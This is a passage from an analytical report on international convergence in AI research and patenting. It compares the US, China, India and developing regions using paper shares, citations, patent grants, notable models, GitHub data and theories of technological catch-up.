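| 2021 | 64 | 33 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 |

The US lead over China among the hundred most cited AI papers fell from 31 papers to 5. This is better evidence of Chinese progress at the frontier than a rise in total papers, because subsidies can increase the number of papers more easily than they can get a paper into the top hundred. But the top hundred is a tiny sample of about 258,000 papers, and a country's count can jump, as Australia's did from 2 in 2023 to 14 in 2024. The 2024 list may also change as papers gather more citations. Hung, who uses a wider set of highly cited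 papers, finds that China has recently taken the lead, but stresses that citations measure influence and visibility more than quality.

### Patents' forward citations and home bias

China received 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, and the United States received 12.1%. But American patents received 51.9% of forward citations to AI patents, while Chinese patents received 29.8%.

The contrast is smaller than it appears because the periods differ. The citation figures cover patents granted from 2010 to 2024, when the US share of grants was often much higher than it is now. That share peaked at 42.8% in 2015, so the US share for the whole period must be lower than that. American patents therefore do receive more than their share of citations, but the advantage is far less than the fourfold one implied by comparing 51.9% with 12.1%. Older patents have also had longer to attract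 citations, which favours the country that led first.

Home bias complicates the comparison further. Patents in every country mostly cite other patents from the same country, partly because inventors and examiners know those patents best. A country whose patents make many citations will therefore also receive many. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 equally good patents, and 80% of the citations in each country's patents are to patents from the same country. If patents in the first country cite 20 earlier patents each and patents in the second cite 5, the first country's patents will receive 17,000 of the 25,000 citations, or 68%, even though they are no better than the second's.

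Stanford HAI says that differences in citation customs and home bias may partly explain why only 19% of American AI patents remain uncited, compared with 32% to 44% elsewhere. It also reports that US filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less often. This is evidence against the view that Chinese AI patents are mostly worthless. Citations are more reliable for comparisons within one country, such as the one in which Wei and colleagues found a decline after 2008, because home bias affects both sides similarly.

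### What papers and patents leave out

Much of the most advanced AI work never appears in papers or patents. Epoch AI, a research group, lists notable AI models, chosen for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or heavy citation. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models released in 2025, and universities one. Partnerships between the two and other organisations made the rest.

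Over roughly the same period, companies became less prominent in the research literature. Papers written by companies alone fell from 17 of the 100 most cited in 2021 to six in 2024. Companies may be publishing less of their best work, and they share less about their models. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models in 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their most resource-intensive systems. But the fall to six papers exaggerates the decline, because it leaves out papers that companies wrote with other kinds of institution. Google contributed to seven of the top 100 papers in 2024 and Microsoft to five.

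Secrecy hides the most AI research in countries where companies do much of it. About a quarter of American AI papers came from industry in 2024, compared with 18% of Chinese ones. Hung suggests that researchers moving from universities to technology companies may partly explain why the American share of papers has fallen while the country remains commercially dominant. If so, some of China's apparent catch-up in AI papers reflects a change in where American researchers work and what their employers let them publish.

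### Counting models, compute and software instead

Other measures record some of what papers and patents miss, and each gives a different picture.

| Share of world total | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2024 (39% have no known country) | 7.3% | 17.8% | 7.6% |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | 0.4% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 53% | 32% | not reported |
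| AI projects on GitHub with at least 10 stars, 2025 | 31.7% | 11.0% | 5.2% |
| Stars given to AI projects on GitHub, all years | 43% | 13% | 4% |

The number of notable models is the best of these measures of capability at the frontier, since a model has to work to make the list. But Epoch AI's staff choose the entries by hand, and a model counts for every country where one of its authors works. The total is also a poor measure of progress over time, since it fell in every major region in 2025 even though the models became more capable. For most developing economies the measure is useless, because a country can build considerable skill before it produces a single notable model.

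Epoch AI can estimate compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, even when a company doesn't disclose it. It uses the hardware and training time, or the model's design. If neither is available, it infers compute from test scores, which makes the estimate partly a measure of performance. By these estimates, American models use more compute than Chinese ones, but nobody can fully confirm the gap because American companies have not reported recent figures. Compute is also only an input to capability, and developers differ in how well they use it. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly published model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

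Software data are more useful than patent data for studying poorer countries. GitHub is a website where programmers share code, and users give projects stars to mark their interest. India has 0.4% of AI patents but 5.2% of the AI projects on GitHub with at least ten stars, a share about 13 times as large. Patent data alone would therefore miss most of that activity. GitHub data understate China's activity because many of its programmers use domestic sites such as Gitee, which the figures leave out. Star counts also favour older projects, which have had more time to collect them, and don't show whether anyone uses the code at work.

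Downloads come closer to measuring use. Stanford HAI reports them for Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, but only for the 200 most popular models each week, which account for about half of all downloads. American developers have lost share to users with no known affiliation, so missing addresses are a problem here, as they are for papers. The figures also count each download toward the developer's country. If a Kenyan hospital downloads a Chinese model, China's total rises and Kenya's does not, although Kenya gained the tool.

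## Which countries are closing the gap in AI papers and patents?

Gerschenkron and Abramovitz gave reasons to expect convergence, in which countries that start behind grow faster because they can borrow what the leaders have already worked out. The sociologist Robert Merton gave a reason to expect the opposite. In 1968 he described the Matthew effect, named after a Gospel verse about giving more to those who already have. If a famous scientist and an obscure one make the same discovery, the famous one tends to get the credit, which brings better students and a wider audience for the next paper. The gap between countries may widen for similar reasons, since talented researchers often move to places that already have many.

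The relative gap between two countries can also shrink while the absolute gap grows. If a leader goes from 1,000 AI papers a year to 3,000 while a follower goes from 10 to 60, the ratio between them falls from 100 to 50, but the difference grows from 990 papers to 2,940. Several studies of AI seem to disagree partly because they measure different gaps.

### Forty years of research by income group

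Mishra and Wang looked for both effects in 56 million science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) articles published from 1980 to 2019. They grouped 218 countries and regions by the World Bank's 2020 income classes: 83 high-income, 56 upper-middle-income, 50 lower-middle-income and 29 low-income.

They counted papers to measure output and relied mainly on saliency, their forecast of a paper's future standing, to measure impact. Saliency borrows from PageRank, the method behind Google's original search engine, and its forecasts come from a program trained on two centuries of citation records. The scores behave like probabilities and can be added up, so a country's share of impact is a simple ratio:

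impact share = saliency of the country's papers in a field / saliency of all papers in that field

In the 1980s, upper-middle-income and lower-middle-income countries produced similar, very small shares of STEM research. By the 2010s, the upper-middle-income group accounted for more than a quarter of the world's output and about 15% of its impact, almost five times as much as the lower-middle-income group.

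Low-income countries narrowed the relative gap with high-income countries between the 1980s and the 2010s, although Mishra and Wang conclude that they are falling behind. Multiplying Mishra and Wang's growth rates for each decade shows that output rose about 30-fold in low-income countries, compared with about sevenfold in high-income countries. But the absolute gap between the two groups widened, and low-income countries fell behind middle-income countries, whose output grew faster still.

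In AI, high-income countries lost ground faster in output than in impact. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting high-income countries and China, assuming that all the figures are shares of the world total.

| | AI papers, 1980s | AI papers, 2010s | AI impact, 1980s | AI impact, 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 93.6% | 68.8% | 97.0% | 80.9% |
| United States (included above) | 56.9% | 20.0% | 70.8% | 33.2% |
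| China | 1.0% | 20.6% | 0.7% | 12.6% |
| 134 other countries and regions | 5.4% | 10.6% | 2.3% | 6.5% |

Rich countries' share of output fell by 25 percentage points, and China gained about 20 of those points. China also gained about 12 of the 16 points that rich countries lost in their share of impact. The other 134 countries and regions together doubled their share of AI papers and nearly tripled their share of impact, but from a tiny base. Much of the catching up with the United States was by other rich countries, whose combined share of impact rose from 26% to 48%. The figures for the 1980s are rough because many older papers lack affiliations.

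The upper-middle-income result therefore mostly reflects China. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) does not include China among the six countries that rose to a higher income class in July 2026, so China remains upper-middle-income until at least the end of June 2027. Its income per head of $14,230 was only $145 below the high-income threshold, according to Human Progress' *China Nearly Enters the World Bank's High-Income Group*. If China crosses that threshold next year, most of the upper-middle-income group's AI research will move to the high-income group, and this reclassification alone will sharply reduce the developing world's share.

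Mishra and Wang's grouping understates convergence because it uses 2020 income classes for all four decades, which puts some countries that caught up among the leaders. South Korea, for example, was much poorer in 1980 than it is now, but its early papers count as rich-country research, so its success adds to the rich group's growth. Abramovitz's sample had the opposite bias, exaggerating convergence because it left out countries that stayed poor.

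### What has changed since 2019

Hung tracks AI papers up to 2025 using fractional counts. The last two rows below come from adding up the shares and subtracting the total from 100%.

| Share of AI papers | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.9% | 28.7% | 20.6% | 35.9% |
| United States | 27.6% | 14.9% | 18.5% | 12.0% |
| European Union (27 members) | 29.5% | 23.0% | 17.3% | 12.4% |
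| India | 1.1% | 3.6% | 8.4% | 9.8% |
| Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Singapore | 23.1% | 14.2% | 12.9% | 11.4% |
| All other countries | 13.8% | 15.7% | 22.3% | 18.5% |

The combined share of AI papers from the United States and the European Union fell from over 57% to under 25%. These shares count only papers with a known country, which leaves out about half the total. China's early peak and later dip partly reflect changes in what OpenAlex collected.

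The last row, "other" countries, is the most relevant to the rest of the developing world, although it also includes rich countries such as Australia and Switzerland. Its share rose to 22% by 2020 and then fell because China's share grew. Among papers from outside China, the "other" countries' share rose from 15% in 2000 to 28% in 2020 and 29% in 2025.

India's rise also makes one of Mishra and Wang's conclusions out of date. India is still a lower-middle-income country, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Mapped* (2026), and it now produces nearly a tenth of the world's AI papers. The lower-middle-income group is no longer marginal in AI, though India may account for most of its gain, just as China does in the upper-middle-income group.

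China has also caught up on citations. Hung calls a paper high-impact if its citations per year put it in the top quarter of AI papers. Among the 12 countries and blocs studied, China had about 48% of the high-impact papers in 2025 and 38% of all papers. The United States had a slightly smaller share of high-impact papers than of all papers, and India had about 8% of high-impact papers and 13% of all papers. Chinese AI papers have averaged more citations than American ones since about 2019. Mishra and Wang found that upper-middle-income countries had caught up in output but not in impact. That no longer seems to hold for China, at least by citation counts. Saliency can't be used to check this because Microsoft has retired the database that supplied it.

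Hung also ran two standard tests from research on economic growth. The test for sigma-convergence measures whether the spread between countries is shrinking. The spread in the logarithm of paper shares fell from 0.99 in 2000 to about 0.94 in 2015, then rose to 1.16 in 2025. The test for beta-convergence measures whether countries with small shares grow faster than those with large ones. The estimated effect was almost exactly zero. But these tests cover only 12 large producers, none of them a low-income country, and count France, Germany and Spain twice, individually and as part of the European Union. The spread widened recently because China pulled away while the former leaders lost more than half their share. Since a follower became the new leader, the pattern fits neither convergence nor the usual form of the Matthew effect.

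In *Convergence analysis of artificial intelligence research capacity*, Javed, Rong and Abbasi (2024) found that countries were slowly drifting apart overall, but that some formed "clubs" whose members converged with one another. Countries converged within four of five groups on research output and three of four on patent grants. Region and income class influenced the process. A developing country may therefore be catching up with others in its club while the whole club falls behind the leaders.

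The poorest regions still produce very little. Stanford HAI could not assign 37% of 2024's AI papers to a region, so the second column below excludes those papers.

| Region | Share of all AI papers, 2024 | Share of papers with a known region |
|---|---|---|
| East Asia and Pacific | 26.4% | 42.2% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 13.5% | 21.6% |
| South Asia | 8.3% | 13.2% |
| North America | 8.2% | 13.1% |
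| Middle East and North Africa | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.8% | 1.3% |

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 15% of the world's people and Latin America about 8%, so missing affiliations would have to be very heavily concentrated in these regions to account for their low shares.

### Patents

Patent offices granted 3,866 AI patents worldwide in 2010 and 131,121 in 2024, a 34-fold increase. China accounts for most of the increase, though subsidies inflated part of its total. Grants also grew in the rest of the world, to about 33,000 in 2024, more than eight times the global total for 2010.

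Counting patents per person changes the ranking. In 2024, South Korea had 14.3 AI patents for every 100,000 people, Luxembourg 12.3, China 7.0, the United States 4.7 and Japan 4.3. The rate then falls to 1.3 in Germany and Singapore and 0.6 in Britain. China is the only developing economy among the 15 countries that Stanford HAI ranks.

*Speed of Catch-Up and Convergence of the Artificial Intelligence Divide* (Jeon, Chang and colleagues, 2024) examines AI investment, robots, AI start-ups and AI patents in 34 to 57 countries. On all four measures, the relative gap between leading and lagging countries narrowed rapidly, while the gap between high-income and middle-income countries narrowed more slowly. Rankings also changed within nearly every group of countries.

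Jeon and colleagues' findings are compatible with the slow divergence that Javed and colleagues found. Relative gaps shrink easily when a lagging country starts near zero, since going from two patents to ten is fivefold growth. The countries Jeon and colleagues studied are also probably not typical, because at most 57 had enough data, and countries that publish statistics on robots and AI investment are likely to have some AI industry already. Their study is better evidence about middle-income countries than about the poorest.

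### India's papers and patents

India had 7.6% of the world's AI papers in 2024 but only 0.4% of AI patents, or about 530 grants. Among papers with a known country, India's share was 12.4%, 31 times its share of patents.

Chinese patenting explains part of this contrast. With China excluded from both totals, India has 17.6% of the remaining papers and 1.6% of the remaining patents, so the ratio of its paper share to its patent share falls from 31 to 11. That is still too large for the usual delay between research and patents to explain, because India already had 8.2% of AI papers in 2015, according to Hung's figures.

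Patent law may explain some of the rest, since India is among the countries that exclude algorithms and computer programs as such from patents. Foreign ownership probably matters too, as in the Bengaluru example. Stanford HAI's comparison of national patent portfolios lists the European Patent Office and WIPO alongside countries, so it may sort patents at least partly by office. If so, it would count an Indian engineer's invention as American whenever the owner patented it only in the United States.

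Weaker research may explain some of the gap. Indian authors contributed to only four of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024, and India's share of high-impact papers is about 60% of its share of all papers. But that difference is too small to reduce patents by a factor of 11. A shortage of people doesn't explain the gap either. India has about 50,000 AI authors and inventors, more than any other country except the United States in data that omit China. Only 19% of them hold a doctorate, compared with 42% in the United States, and a third have a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. Many probably build software, which more often produces code than patents.

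If Indian engineers are inventing for foreign owners, India has the skills but does not control the inventions. If universities are publishing work that no company uses, the link between research and industry is weak. An analyst could begin to distinguish between these explanations by counting Indian inventors on American AI patents.

### How close China has come to the United States

Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, examined about 713,000 AI papers from 2000 to 2019. Papers by Chinese authors alone outnumbered papers by American authors alone from 2014. The American lead in quality shrank but survived. Min and colleagues measured it with a ratio:

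top-20% score = country's papers among the world's most cited 20% / 20% of the country's papers

A country with 100 papers scores 1 if 20 of them, the expected number, are in the top fifth, and 0.5 if only 10 are. China rose from about 0.5 to nearly 1, while the United States almost always scored above 1.5. American researchers also remained well ahead at the leading AI conferences. Hung found that Chinese papers overtook American ones in average citations around 2019, which suggests that the balance changed soon after these data end, although the two studies use different databases and measures.

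Min and colleagues also measured how far China lagged behind the United States in its choice of topics. For each year of American research, they looked for the year of Chinese research with the most similar keywords. The lag averaged 5.6 years for 2000–2009, then fell to five years for 2010, one year for 2015 and zero for 2018. Because the data stop in 2019, the lag for 2018 could not have been more than one year. The one-year lag for 2015, when up to four years was possible, is better evidence that China had caught up in its choice of topics.

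The subject matter of patents has converged in a similar way. Fang and colleagues found that AI's share of patents granted rose from 3% in 2014 to 20.5% in 2023 at the Chinese office, and from 15% to 21.2% at the American one. In both countries, planning and control was the largest branch of AI, followed by vision and hardware. The Chinese office granted 3.8 times as many AI patents as the American one in 2023, but it also granted 3.9 times as many patents of all kinds. China's lead in AI patents therefore reflects its lead in patenting generally rather than a special emphasis on AI. That lead is also recent, since each office granted about 650,000 AI patents over 2010–2023.

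Other countries have moved in the same direction. Stanford HAI scored the overlap between national AI patent portfolios from 0 to 1, and India scored close to 0.8 with both the United States and China. Denmark's portfolio was the least similar, at 0.52 with the United States and 0.45 with China, because its AI patents concentrate on wind power and other energy technology. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025) also finds that countries worldwide are converging on American lines of innovation, and that Europe has few AI patents but relatively good ones. A country's portfolio can therefore become more like the leader's without the country narrowing the gap in quantity.

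AI patents at the Chinese and American offices differ more in who holds them than in the technology they cover. Five of the ten largest holders at the Chinese office are universities, including Zhejiang and Tsinghua, and a sixth is State Grid, a state-owned electricity company. The ten largest holders at the American office are all companies, and five of them, including Canon, Samsung and Sony, are Japanese or Korean. The American figures in this comparison therefore partly reflect the strength of Asian electronics firms.

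Fang and colleagues argue that Chinese universities and state firms produce useful inventions. The evidence they give is that private companies cite these organisations' patents more readily than one another's, but the study's figures do not support that comparison. After adjustment for how many patents each group holds, 47% of private companies' citations went to other private companies, 32% to state firms and 21% to universities and research institutes. The researchers added the last two to get 53%. If companies had no preference, each of the three groups would get a third, so private companies favour one another's patents. They still cite the public sector substantially, which is evidence against calling its patents worthless.

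Fang and colleagues estimated the value of patents from changes in a company's share price around the time a patent was granted or published. AI patents were worth more than other patents in both countries and in every branch of AI. The premium tended to be larger in software fields such as machine learning and language processing than in hardware. The method uses the company's total market value to convert share-price changes into money, so a patent looks more valuable when a very large company owns it. Some of the premium may therefore come from the size of AI companies. The method also leaves out unlisted companies and universities.

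Chinese patents lean on American ones more than the reverse. Fang and colleagues adjusted citations for the number of earlier patents available to cite:

reliance on foreign patents = (citations to foreign patents / stock of foreign patents) / (citations to domestic patents / stock of domestic patents)

A score of 1 means that inventors cite foreign and domestic patents equally often, after adjusting for how many of each there are to cite. Chinese and American patents relied on each other more after 2005. Chinese AI patents relied on American patents more than other Chinese patents did, while American AI patents relied on Chinese patents less than other American patents did.

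This seems to contradict Stanford HAI's finding that American filings often cite Chinese patents while Chinese filings cite American ones far less, but both can be true. Suppose inventors can cite one million American patents and two million Chinese ones. Chinese AI patents make 40,000 citations to American patents and 60,000 to Chinese ones, while American AI patents make 100,000 citations to Chinese patents and 500,000 to American ones. American patents then cite Chinese patents more often than the reverse. The adjusted measure of reliance divides citations per available foreign patent by citations per available domestic patent. Chinese reliance on American patents is 0.04/0.03, or 1.3, and American reliance on Chinese patents is 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. This measure is more informative about who learns from whom, although American inventors may also overlook Chinese patents because they cannot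 read them.

### Does co-authorship cause catch-up?

Mishra and Wang think international collaboration helps explain China's rise. They cite preferential attachment, the tendency of new links in a network to go to members who already have many. A newcomer who writes with an established scientist joins that scientist's network and gets noticed sooner. But the same process can produce the Matthew effect, in which readers credit the famous partner, so the theory does not predict which will happen.

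In 2019, papers co-written by Chinese and American researchers made up 15.7% of China's AI papers but 35.0% of their impact. On average, they had about 2.9 times the impact of China's other AI papers. For the United States, joint papers were 16.3% of output and 17.5% of impact, so they had only slightly more impact on average than its other papers. Joint papers therefore had roughly the influence of ordinary American ones. Chinese researchers may have learned from their partners or gained an audience through them. Or Americans may have chosen to work with China's best researchers, who would have written influential papers anyway. Some of the difference is also because the database counted Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as American.

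To make the comparison fairer, Min and colleagues matched 3,229 joint AI papers with papers by only Chinese or only American authors from the same year and the same journal or conference, with the same number of authors. Citations differed significantly among the three groups. In a separate, unmatched comparison for 2017–2021, 6.1% of joint papers were among the most cited 1%, compared with 4.9% of American papers without Chinese authors and 3.3% of Chinese papers without American authors. Matching removes differences between fields and venues, but it doesn't account for the researchers' ability or computing power. It may also hide a benefit of collaboration if working with Americans helped Chinese researchers get into better conferences.

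Collaboration cannot explain most of China's growth in volume. Chinese authors wrote more than 70% of the country's AI papers without foreign partners, and joint papers with Americans made up less than 12% in Min and colleagues' data. Even by Mishra and Wang's higher figures, China would have kept 84% of its AI output and 65% of its impact in 2019 without those papers. These figures don't count what researchers learned from foreign partners, or while studying abroad, and later used in their own papers. The size of that indirect contribution is unknown.

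The evidence is weaker for poorer countries. Mishra and Wang suggest that a lack of similar collaboration may explain why lower-middle-income and low-income countries fell behind, but they measured collaboration only among the United States, Europe and China. Their advice that other developing countries follow China's example is therefore based on one country's experience, and China was also spending heavily on universities and research at the time.

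A stronger test would use a change in collaboration unrelated to the researchers' quality. From 2018, for example, the US government investigated many scientists with links to China, which made joint work riskier for good and bad researchers alike. If co-authorship causes catch-up, Chinese teams that depended on American partners should have fallen behind similar teams that did not. None of these studies makes that comparison.

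Formal ties between countries may not be enough to spread AI knowledge. *Owning the Intelligence* studies citations between AI patents using a gravity model, which predicts flows between countries from their size and distance. Technological capability and specialisation mattered most, and European Union membership did not significantly increase knowledge flows between members. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that a country needs some expertise of its own before it can learn much from others, although patent citations and joint papers are different kinds of contact.

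## Is AI the kind of technology in which latecomers have caught up before?

South Korea and Taiwan caught up partly by moving into particular kinds of technology, and Keun Lee, an economist at Seoul National University, has used patents to identify what those technologies had in common. If AI shares their features, other latecomers may be able to catch up in a similar way. *The National Innovation System (NIS) and Readiness for the 4th Industrial Revolution* (Lee and Lee, 2018) summarises the findings and measures. It uses American patents for every country, because patent offices apply different standards and the American office has recorded citations for much longer than the Korean one.

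### What Korean and Taiwanese patents had in common

Technology cycle time measures how quickly knowledge goes out of date. If a phone-display patent granted in 2015 cites patents granted in 2013, 2012, 2010 and 2009, the cited patents are 2, 3, 5 and 6 years old, and the cycle time is their average age, 4 years. A drug patent from 2015 that cites patents from 2005, 1999, 1995 and 1985 has a cycle time of 19 years. Some researchers use the median instead, because a single old citation can distort the average. If the display patent also cited one from 1975, the average would rise from 4 to 11.2 years, but the median would rise only from 4 to 5.

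Localisation measures how far a country's inventors build on one another's work:

localisation = share of citations in the country's patents that go to its own patents − share of citations in other countries' patents that go to the country's patents

If 25% of the citations in Korean patents go to Korean patents, and 3% of the citations in other countries' patents do, Korea's localisation is 22 percentage points. Subtracting the 3% corrects for size, because a country with many patents gets more citations from everyone.

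Lee and his co-authors also measured how concentrated patenting was, by squaring each holder's share of a country's patents and adding the squares. The result is 0.25 if four firms hold 25% each, and 0.52 if one firm holds 70% and three hold 10% each.

| Measure | South Korea and Taiwan from the mid-1980s |
|---|---|
| Cycle time | Moved into fields with shorter cycles |
| Localisation | Rose from the level of other middle-income countries to the rich-country average by the late 1990s |
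| Diversification (how many of 438 patent classes a country is active in) | Rose to the rich-country average |
| Concentration among patent holders | Much like other developing countries |
| Originality (the variety of fields that patents cite) | Much like other developing countries, and lower than in Latin America |

Korea and Taiwan spread their patenting across more fields, but not noticeably across more firms. In the 2010s Korea's patents were more concentrated in a few firms than those of Germany, France, Britain or Italy. *From catch-up to frontier* (Jee and Hötte, 2025) examined 271,515 American patents of Korean applicants and found that ten applicants held 88% of them. Nine of the ten were large conglomerates such as Samsung and LG.

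Before the mid-1980s, both economies specialised in textiles and clothing, where technology changes slowly. They then entered electronics, semiconductors and digital television one after another. Lee argues that where knowledge ages fast, the old patents of established firms matter less, so newcomers have less to license or invent around. New products also arrive more often, which gives newcomers more chances to grow. Because newcomers need less old foreign knowledge, their inventors can build on one another's work sooner.

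The evidence is correlational. Lee found that growth in income per head was associated with patenting in short-cycle fields in the successful East Asian economies. Elsewhere it was associated with patenting in long-cycle fields, such as pharmaceuticals in rich countries and clothing in other middle-income countries. Very few economies have made the East Asian transition, and they did so while world demand for electronics was booming, so the effect of short cycles is hard to separate from that of choosing the right industry. Short cycles also make a newcomer's own patents lose value quickly, so the newcomer has to keep inventing to hold its position.

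### Windows of opportunity and leapfrogging

Carlota Perez and Luc Soete argued in 1988 that latecomers have their best chance when one technology is replacing another, which they called a window of opportunity. In Lee's account of their reasoning, nobody has built specialised machinery early in a technology's life, so everyone produces in small volumes and large firms have no cost advantage. No company dominates yet, and a country with well-trained people can acquire the knowledge. The leaders have invested in the old technology and want to recover their money.

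Latecomers who take such a chance are leapfrogging. They may skip a generation of technology and adopt the one leaders use now, or adopt an emerging technology before the leaders do.

Korean television makers caught up by moving to digital technology before their Japanese rivals. Japanese firms led in analogue high-definition television in the late 1980s. In 1989 Korea's government set up a committee of 17 institutions to develop high-definition sets, at first under strong Japanese influence. After the American company GI demonstrated digital television in 1990, the Koreans switched to digital. The industry had not yet agreed on an American standard, so they assigned different companies to follow the rival versions, and Korean firms were the first to make sets for the one it chose. Japan's government tried to move to digital in 1994, but companies that had invested heavily in analogue resisted.

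Lee adds two other kinds of window. One is a change in demand, such as a recession. The Korean steelmaker POSCO, for example, bought the latest equipment cheaply during the slump of the 1980s. The other is government action that favours newcomers. In 1993 Korea made a mobile-phone technology from the American firm Qualcomm its national standard, which gave local manufacturers a home market.

Leapfrogging can fail if a country picks the wrong technology or finds no buyers for the right one. It also requires absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use outside knowledge. The Korean television makers already knew how to manufacture sets, Samsung opened a laboratory in New Jersey to follow American research, and LG bought 15% of the American firm Zenith and later the rest. Lee's cases are mostly successes, so they show that latecomers can leapfrog but not how often they succeed when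 they try.

### Utility models as a learning device

Short-cycle fields may be easier to enter, but a beginner's first inventions are usually small improvements that do not qualify for a patent. About 70 countries protect such improvements with utility models, which require a smaller advance and last for less time. Korea's now last 10 years, compared with 20 for a patent. The device must still be new worldwide, so a copy does not qualify.

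Jee and Hötte tested whether these minor inventions helped Korea later. They checked whether each Korean patent at the US patent office cited a Korean utility model, either directly or through a chain of other patents. Patents with such a link were cited about 13% more often than those without one, after allowing for age, team size and other differences. The advantage was about 5% for foreign citations alone. Patents linked to ordinary Korean patents had no comparable advantage.

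The result fits the idea that engineers learned by adapting foreign devices and then moved on to harder problems. But patents that cited a utility model directly received no more foreign citations than those with no link. The advantage in foreign citations came entirely from indirect links, which more than half of Korea's US patents had by the late 2010s. A patent in a busy field such as electronics is likely to have a long chain of Korean predecessors and to attract citations. The study controls only for very broad differences between fields, so some of the effect may come from the field rather than from learning.

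Korea's experience applies only partly to AI. Its utility models cover the shape, structure or combination of articles, but not methods, so a new way to train a neural network could not qualify, though a fruit-sorting machine with a camera might. Weak examination is also a risk. Korea stopped examining utility models in depth in 1999, to help small firms and short-cycle technologies, and resumed in 2006 after a surge of poor and abusive registrations.

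### Does AI knowledge age quickly?

Lee and Lee (2021), in *Is the fourth industrial revolution a continuation of the third industrial revolution*, compared AI and other recent digital technologies with the earlier information technologies that Korea and Taiwan had entered. The newer technologies have longer cycle times, but cycle times have lengthened across technology as a whole. When the researchers adjusted for this, the difference disappeared or reversed.

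AI can have a longer cycle time than information technology had, yet one that is just as short relative to the average for its time. In a hypothetical example, if information technology had a cycle time of 6 years when the average was 10, and AI has one of 7.5 years when the average is 12.5, both are 60% of the average. The newer technologies do have shorter cycles than the average technology of the 2010s. On this measure, AI is still one of the easier fields for a latecomer to enter, though not as easy as electronics was in the 1980s.

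Cycle time in AI is not fixed. In *Dynamic patterns of AI technology diffusion*, Lee, 황 and Cho (2025) compared 1,228 American AI patents from 2011–2015 with 5,624 from 2016–2020. They found a statistically significant difference between the two periods in the median age of the patents that each one cited. Even a small change can be significant in samples this large, so the test does not settle whether AI is a short-cycle field. They also grouped the patents by how citations to them built up over time. In the later period, 89% belonged to a group that spread gradually, and only a small minority spread explosively.

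A latecomer's chances depend on what AI patents cite as much as on how old the citations are. Lee and Lee (2021) found that AI patents keep citing earlier information technology, which makes AI more a continuation of that technology than a break from it. This favours countries that already developed electronics industries, such as Korea and Taiwan, which hold many of the older patents, over countries such as Kenya, which holds hardly any. But the newer technologies draw more on science, and anyone may use a published result. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei relied heavily on scientific papers while catching up with Ericsson, partly because using them carries no risk of a patent dispute.

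Patents are only one barrier to entry, however. Training the most advanced models takes huge amounts of computing power and data, which an entrant must pay for again with each generation. When technology ages quickly, rivals' old patents lose value, but entrants must also spend more often to keep up. Korean firms entered the memory chip industry despite the heavy spending it required, investing during downturns while established producers held back. But those firms were conglomerates with state support, and a country without such companies would find it harder to copy them.

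### Relatedness and complexity

Countries usually move into technologies close to those they already know. Economists call this closeness relatedness and often measure it by how frequently two technologies appear in the same patent. Of 1,000 patents, suppose 200 concern computing and 100 concern control systems. Chance alone would put both in 20 patents. If 60 patents combine them, the two fields are related, with a score of 3. Complexity captures how hard a technology is to master. A field is complex if few countries specialise in it and those countries also specialise in other rare fields. Specialisation itself is a ratio:

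specialisation = field's share of the country's patents / field's share of the world's patents

A score of 1 or more counts as a specialisation.

*An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (Leusin, Jindra and Hain, 2021) applied these measures to 42,971 AI inventions first filed between 1974 and 2018. Inventors in the United States, Japan, South Korea and China made more than 92% of them. AI inventions were consistently concentrated in four of 35 technological fields: computer technology, IT methods for management, control, and measurement. The researchers called these fields AI's core and compared them with each country's specialisations across all its patents.

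Japan was at first specialised in all four core fields but gradually lost ground. The United States had no specialisation in these fields at the start and had three by the end. South Korea moved from chemistry towards AI-related fields in 1989–2003, then lost its specialisation in computer technology. China also began mainly in chemistry and moved only slowly towards AI, but it became a large producer of AI patents, entering through simpler fields on the edge of AI that were closer to what it already did. Leusin and colleagues conclude that latecomers have several entry points.

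Specialisations within AI usually lasted only where a country was already strong in the same field. China specialised in AI for medical technology and for speech without that background, and lost both specialisations in the next period. Only Korea's specialisation in speech processing lasted without prior strength in the field.

The evidence that China's capabilities were far from AI is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Leusin and colleagues describe China as having very few capabilities directly related to AI, yet they count it as specialised in two of the four core fields in 2004–2018. They are also inconsistent about Japan, counting no core specialisation in that period but elsewhere listing computer technology as one. They included applications that patent offices never granted, so subsidised filings may have shaped China's profile. All four countries they studied became major producers,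 so the study cannot show how often other countries tried to enter AI and failed.

Later data also suggest that China isn't specialised in AI. *Owning the Intelligence* calculates specialisation in AI as a whole for 2010–2023 and gives the United States 5.15, South Korea 2.09, Japan 0.86 and China only 0.47. But these scores appear to compare each country with the rest of the world, while the paper's stated formula uses the world total and would give China about 0.76.

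A larger problem is that China's total of 14.7 million patents probably includes utility models or other lesser patents, since Fang and colleagues counted only 5.4 million grants at the Chinese office over the same years. With 5.4 million as the base, AI's share of Chinese patents rises from 1.5% to about 4%, and China's specialisation score is slightly above 1. Fang and colleagues' classifier also finds almost equal AI shares at the Chinese and American offices in 2023. The later data therefore give no firm reason to think that AI is still underrepresented in China's patents.

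### Who learns from whom

The gravity model in *Owning the Intelligence* also gives the size of each influence on citations between countries. It predicts the number of citations from one country's patents to another's AI patents in a given year:

expected citations = exp(a + b × ln(AI patents of citing country) + c × ln(AI patents of cited country) + other factors)

The other factors include distance, language, income, research spending and how similar the two countries' AI patents are. The estimate for b is 0.79, so expected citations rise by about 73% if the citing country doubles its AI patents. The estimate for c is 0.65, so they rise by about 56% if the cited country doubles its AI patents. Doubling the distance between two countries cuts citations by about a third when the model leaves out the AI variables and measures of economic size, but by only about 5% when it includes them. A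 shared official language still raises citations by more than half.

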